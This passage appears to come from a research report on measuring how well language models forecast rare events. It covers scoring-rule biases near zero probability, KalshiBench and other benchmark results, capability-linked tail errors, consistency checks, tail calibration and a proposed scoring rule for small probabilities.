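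Testing forecasts only on resolved questions can severely bias the results for rare events. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether a different disaster will happen in the next ten years, and each disaster has a 1% chance per year. After one year, about ten disasters have happened and the other 990 questions are still open. The test would include only those ten disasters, so a correct forecast of about 10% for the decade would look far too low.

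Questions written from news articles have a similar bias, because reporters mostly write about things that happened. One example from Paleka and colleagues is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. A sensible forecaster would put the chance far below 1%, but the answer is yes. A model could score well on such questions by learning how they are written, without any information about the risks. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one set of news-based questions with four options, and it reached up to 80% accuracy without access to any news, compared with 25% for guessing.

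### What scoring rules reward near zero

Most forecasting tests use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Two common ones are the Brier score, which averages squared errors, and the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A lower score is better under both rules.

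For an event with a true risk of 0.1%, these are the expected losses above those of a correct forecast:

| Forecast | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0% | 0.000001 | infinite |

The Brier losses are too small to notice in an ordinary test. GPT-5's average Brier score in the Kalshi test was 0.184, with a margin of error of 0.006. Even if the model stated 1% instead of 0.1% on every question, its score would change by only about a 75th of that margin. The same error would make the agent refuse to run the database command, which has a break-even risk of 0.2%.

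An average Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to work on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with an even chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers their score on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better (lower) overall score of about 0.1.

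The logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities, but it treats errors in the two directions unequally. Near zero, overstating a risk tenfold adds almost five times as much to the expected penalty as understating it tenfold. An operator who fears a catastrophe would usually want understatement to be penalized more. A forecast of "0%" for an event that happens does receive an infinite penalty, but that penalty cannot distinguish between two models that have each made this error once.

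Calibration, another common measure, can rank forecasters in the wrong order. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the favorites wins, so the 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time, and this forecaster looks worse calibrated. The logarithmic score ranks the two correctly, with a total loss of 3.2 for the better-informed forecaster and 5.6 for the other.

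### Lowest allowed forecasts and wrong records

A tester can avoid infinite penalties by setting a lowest allowed forecast, but this hides the errors that matter most for catastrophes. If the limit is 0.1%, a model that writes "0%" gets the same score as one that writes "0.1%", a loss of 6.9 if the event happens. But a scaffold that uses the raw answer of "0%" would drop the catastrophe term from its expected-utility calculation. With a limit of 1%, forecasts of 0.5% and one in a million get the same score.

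The Kalshi test accepted any number from 0 to 1, so models could give forecasts below one percent. KalshiBench, another benchmark that uses Kalshi questions, asks for a number from 0 to 100. This doesn't rule out decimals, but models seldom used them in Dai and Wang's pilot on confidence ratings.

Mistakes in the recorded outcomes create a floor, just as misread memories do in Costello and Watts's formula. If every event in a test has a true risk of 0.1% but the tester records 1% of the outcomes wrongly, the apparent frequency is about 1.1%. A model that always answers "1.1%" then gets the best expected score, ahead of one that correctly answers "0.1%". A developer who trained a model on these scores would teach it to overstate very small risks.

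The problem also affects tests in which rare events are a small minority. Paleka and colleagues assume that true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and that a share η of the outcomes is wrong. A forecaster can then improve the expected logarithmic score by never going below

2η / (1 + 2η),

and never going above 100% minus that value. For an error rate of 1%, the best lower limit is about 2%, and for 5% it is about 9%. These are realistic rates, since an earlier study reported errors of 1% to 5% when it used an online search tool to settle its questions.

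### Models' low forecasts on real questions

In 2024, the developers of an early forecasting system said that language models avoided extreme values, such as those below 5%, even when the evidence supported them. They added that this need not harm calibration. Calibration compares forecasts with outcomes within each range of probabilities, so it cannot test a model below 5% if the model makes no forecasts there.

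More recent models give lower forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench and tested five models on 300 questions that were settled in October and November 2025. Each model answered "yes" or "no" and then stated its confidence that the answer was "yes". The table covers the forecasts below 10%. Its last two columns show the accuracy of the models' yes-or-no answers and the accuracy, calculated from Nel's results, that they would have had if every forecast above 50% had counted as "yes".

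| Model | Forecasts below 10% | Average forecast | Events that happened | Accuracy of answers | Accuracy implied by forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 5.4% | 7 | 69% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 38 | 4.7% | 10 | 67% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 3.9% | 26 | 66% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4.8% | 2 | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3.0% | 0 | 65% | 41% |

Four of the models probably misread the request at least some of the time. Of GPT-5.2's 300 forecasts, 299 were above 50%, although only 40% of the events happened and 65% of its answers were right. It apparently stated its confidence in its own answer, whether that was "yes" or "no". The mismatch in the last two columns suggests that Kimi-K2, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 often did the same, so their low forecasts are hard to interpret.

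Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts are better evidence because they mostly agree with its answers. Its 36 low forecasts implied that about two of the events would happen, but seven did. If the forecasts had been right, the chance of at least seven would have been below 1%. The forecasts were too low, which is the opposite of a floor effect and would make an agent too willing to act. But the model was given no news articles with the questions, a few confused answers may have inflated the count, and 36 forecasts averaging 5% can't show what the model does at 0.1%.

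Models with access to current information seem to do better. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models summaries of news articles and 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models were often overconfident about likely events but "decently well-calibrated" for events with less than a 10% chance. Even if each of the 464 events had had a 0.1% chance, fewer than one would have been expected to occur.

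In the Kalshi test by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when its forecast was below 10% or above 90%, a range the models used often. This is a good result, but it is weaker evidence of independent judgment because the prompts included current market prices. If traders price a team's chance of winning at 2%, a model can give a good low forecast by copying them. It cannot do this for the chance that a particular command will destroy a company's records, because no market exists for that risk. The analysis also grouped forecasts into ranges ten percentage points wide, so it could have missed the error if a model answered "5%" for risks of 0.1%.

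### More capable models and worse distributions

Yes-or-no questions can miss errors in how a model spreads probability over larger and smaller outcomes. In May 2026, Merrill, Lee and Karger, three researchers connected with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse forecasts of how probability is spread over such outcomes on some problems. They used a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations compete. They stopped each game partway through, gave a model a written report on the situation, and asked about quantities such as the future size of treasuries, territories and populations.

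Some questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a treasury would exceed its earlier level. For the others, each model stated five percentiles of the future value, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers graded these distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. They compared the results with each model's place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

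More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of +0.45 across 27 models. When models stated full distributions, the correlation across 28 models was +0.67 at the shortest forecasting horizon but −0.42 at the longest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The question format did not cause this difference. Merrill and colleagues converted the stated distributions for the four quantities that often declined into yes-or-no forecasts, and the correlation was +0.50, compared with −0.51 when the full distributions were scored.

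The difference came mainly from the 90th percentile. More capable models raised their high estimates in response to rapid growth, but their low estimates were about the same as those of weaker models. When a war or some other shock ended the growth, the high estimates were far above the actual value.

Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation with 50 simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The correlation was −0.62. In a comparison with linear growth and a similar sudden drop, it was +0.61, so the drop alone didn't cause the problem. (An appendix describes the linear result as null instead of positive, but neither version shows capable models doing worse.)

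Two sizes of Llama 3.1 were also compared before and after post-training. On the simulated epidemics, post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Larger size and post-training both made long-range forecasts worse.

The pattern appeared in real data too:

| Data | Rank correlation at long horizons |
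|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 periods of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| Recent influenza seasons | +0.14, not significant |

The researchers chose the first three sets because growth had ended abruptly in each, so those results don't show how often models would fail in practice. The measles data are more convincing because they cover 1,339 state-seasons that the researchers didn't select for severity. Influenza grew less explosively, which fits the proposed explanation.

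Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the correlation for COVID-19, from −0.49 to +0.39, but made no difference for hyperinflation. Models recognized the hyperinflation crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions, so lack of knowledge was not the obstacle. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

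Whether the more capable models' upper tails were worse depends on the measure. Outcomes should fall below the stated 90th percentile 90% of the time. On average across models, they did so only 61% of the time for the declining quantities in the game and 21% for measles at 16 weeks, but more capable models came closer to 90%. These models scored worse overall because the continuous ranked probability score also depends on how far off an estimate is.

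Suppose seven of ten epidemics end with 100 cases and three with 1,000. One model's estimate of the 90th percentile is 500 cases, and another's is 10,000. The outcome falls below the first estimate 70% of the time and below the second 100% of the time, so the second is closer to the target of 90%. But the standard penalty for a 90th-percentile estimate is 0.1 times the gap when the estimate is above the outcome and 0.9 times the gap when it is below. The average penalty is 163 for the first model and 963 for the second.

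Both results matter for expected utility. If an agent needs to know only whether a loss will happen, a yes-or-no probability is enough, and more capable models gave better ones. In the measles data, they did so even for thresholds that only a tenth of outcomes exceeded. When the size of the loss also matters, the agent needs the full distribution, and one enormous estimate at the high end can determine the expected utility.

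The paper provides no direct evidence about probabilities below one percent, since the highest percentile in its forecasts was the 90th. It supports the more general conclusion that a model's success on yes-or-no questions doesn't guarantee accurate tail estimates. The most capable model in the main comparison was Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may behave differently.

### Events with known frequencies

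A tester doesn't need to wait for rare events if their frequencies are already known. The test could include 80 kinds of event, ten at each order of magnitude from 10% down to 1 in 100 million. The model states a probability for each, and the tester fits a line:

log(stated probability) = a + b × log(true probability).

A perfect model has a slope, b, of 1 and an intercept, a, of 0. A model that overstates every risk tenfold also has a slope of 1, but its line is one order of magnitude higher. A slope of 0.5 means that the model's estimates span half as many orders of magnitude as the true frequencies. With that slope, a model that correctly states 10% for the most common events would state about 1 in 32,000 for events with a true frequency of 1 in 100 million.

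If a model's individual errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, this test can estimate the slope to within about 0.1 using 80 events. Checking the smallest of these probabilities by counting outcomes would take hundreds of millions of questions.

The slope can still be misleading. A model that is right at 10% and 1% but writes "1%" for everything rarer has a slope of only about 0.08, which makes it look wrong everywhere, so the tester should also plot the individual answers. Zero has no logarithm, so the tester must count answers of zero separately. If the slope is stable across subjects, it could also supply the constant for a log-odds correction.

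Choosing the test events is harder than fitting the line, because a model can recall published frequencies and calculate others, such as the chance that 20 coin tosses all land heads. Private maintenance records would avoid this problem, though few will cover events as rare as 1 in 100 million.

Simulations could provide some of the missing evidence. A tester could restart a strategy game 100,000 times from the same position, count how often a particular civilization collapses, and compare that frequency with the probability a model gives. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to test people in simulated worlds for much the same reason. No published study appears to have measured the slope for a language model over this range.

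### Consistency between related forecasts

Some errors in forecasts can be found without outcomes or known frequencies, by checking whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. The chance that a fire destroys both a database and its backup can't exceed the chance that it destroys the database. The chance of losing the records within ten years can't be lower than the chance of losing them within one year. If the risk is a constant 0.1% per year, the ten-year risk is about 1%.

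A model that gives a catastrophe a 1% chance over the next month, the next year and the next decade is not strictly inconsistent, but its answers imply that all the danger falls in the first month. A tester who has no reason to expect that can suspect a floor effect. The test is most useful when the model answers each question in a separate conversation, since otherwise it could adjust its later answers to fit the first.

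Adding up a model's forecasts for mutually exclusive events can also reveal a floor on the probabilities it states. If a model never states a probability below 2%, its forecasts for each of 100 cardinals being elected pope will add up to at least 200%.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, as in Costello and Watts's account. A model could state probabilities of 0.1% for one year and 1% for ten years, and both could be a hundred times too high.

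The developers who noticed in 2024 that models avoided low values also said that their system's probabilities for a question and its reverse generally didn't add up to 100%. Yang and colleagues report better results for newer models, most of which handled nested and mutually exclusive questions correctly on a sample of 100 Kalshi events. They consider this ability largely mature. But these were ordinary market questions, and no published test appears to check consistency specifically for risks below one percent.

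### Calibration in the tail

Weather forecasters face a related problem when they predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and care most about its extremes. A forecast can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about floods, because floods happen on a tiny share of days. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks that apply above a high threshold.

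The first check compares how often the quantity exceeds the threshold with the forecast frequency. If the average forecast gives a 1% chance of more than 50 millimeters of rain, about 100 of 10,000 days should exceed that level. The second check uses only those 100 days and tests whether the excess rain was as large as the forecasts implied. For example, rainfall on about half of those days should exceed the forecast median for days above the threshold. A forecaster passes if both checks hold increasingly well as the threshold rises.

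Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who gives every extreme level a tenth of its true probability can still describe the sizes of extreme events correctly, and so pass only the second check. Another forecaster may predict the right number of extreme days but expect them at the wrong times, passing the first check and failing the second because the extremes are larger than forecast for the days on which they occur.

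Citing earlier work, Allen and colleagues explain that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. A forecast can match the truth except at levels so extreme that the difference barely changes the expected score. They also prove that combining several scoring rules doesn't solve the problem.

The method has been applied to rainfall forecasts in Europe, but no published study appears to have used it on language models. The measles data would be a reasonable place to start if models also stated a 99th percentile. If their forecasts were correct, outcomes would exceed that percentile in about 13 of the 1,339 state-seasons, enough for a rough first check. For a 99.99th percentile, the expected number would be about 0.1, so the sample would again be too small.

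### A scoring rule for small probabilities

When the true probability is known, a tester can choose a scoring rule that handles small numbers better than the standard ones. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu proposed one alongside their method for estimating a model's rare outputs. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is the integral of

(t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α)

from t = q to t = p. The constant α controls how the rule treats errors in each direction, and ε is a tiny shift that keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Ignoring that shift, the choice of α has these effects:

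| α | Equivalent measure | Penalty for a tenfold overestimate, compared with a tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error | 100 times as large |
| 1 | Logarithmic score, near zero | 4.8 times as large |
| 1.5 | None in common use | The same |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | About a fifth as large |

An operator who fears missed catastrophes would set α above 1.5. With α at 2 and ε at a thousandth of the true probability, an estimate of zero is penalized about 150 times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. This is severe, but the tester can still compare two models that each gave one estimate of zero. The result depends on ε, so the tester has to fix ε before seeing the estimates.

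The penalty for a given relative error also changes with the true probability unless α is 2. Parulekar and Liu correct this by multiplying each penalty by q^(α − 2), so that a tenfold error counts about equally at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The tester can add another weight to make errors on rarer events count more.

Parulekar and Liu used the rule to grade their estimates of how likely small models were to produce rare outputs, for which the true probabilities were known. No published study appears to have applied the rule to probabilities that a model states. The rule can't make up for the lack of outcomes in a test on real catastrophes, because its weighting requires the true probability. It would suit a test on events with known frequencies, where it could penalize an answer of "0%" heavily while still letting the other answers affect the score.
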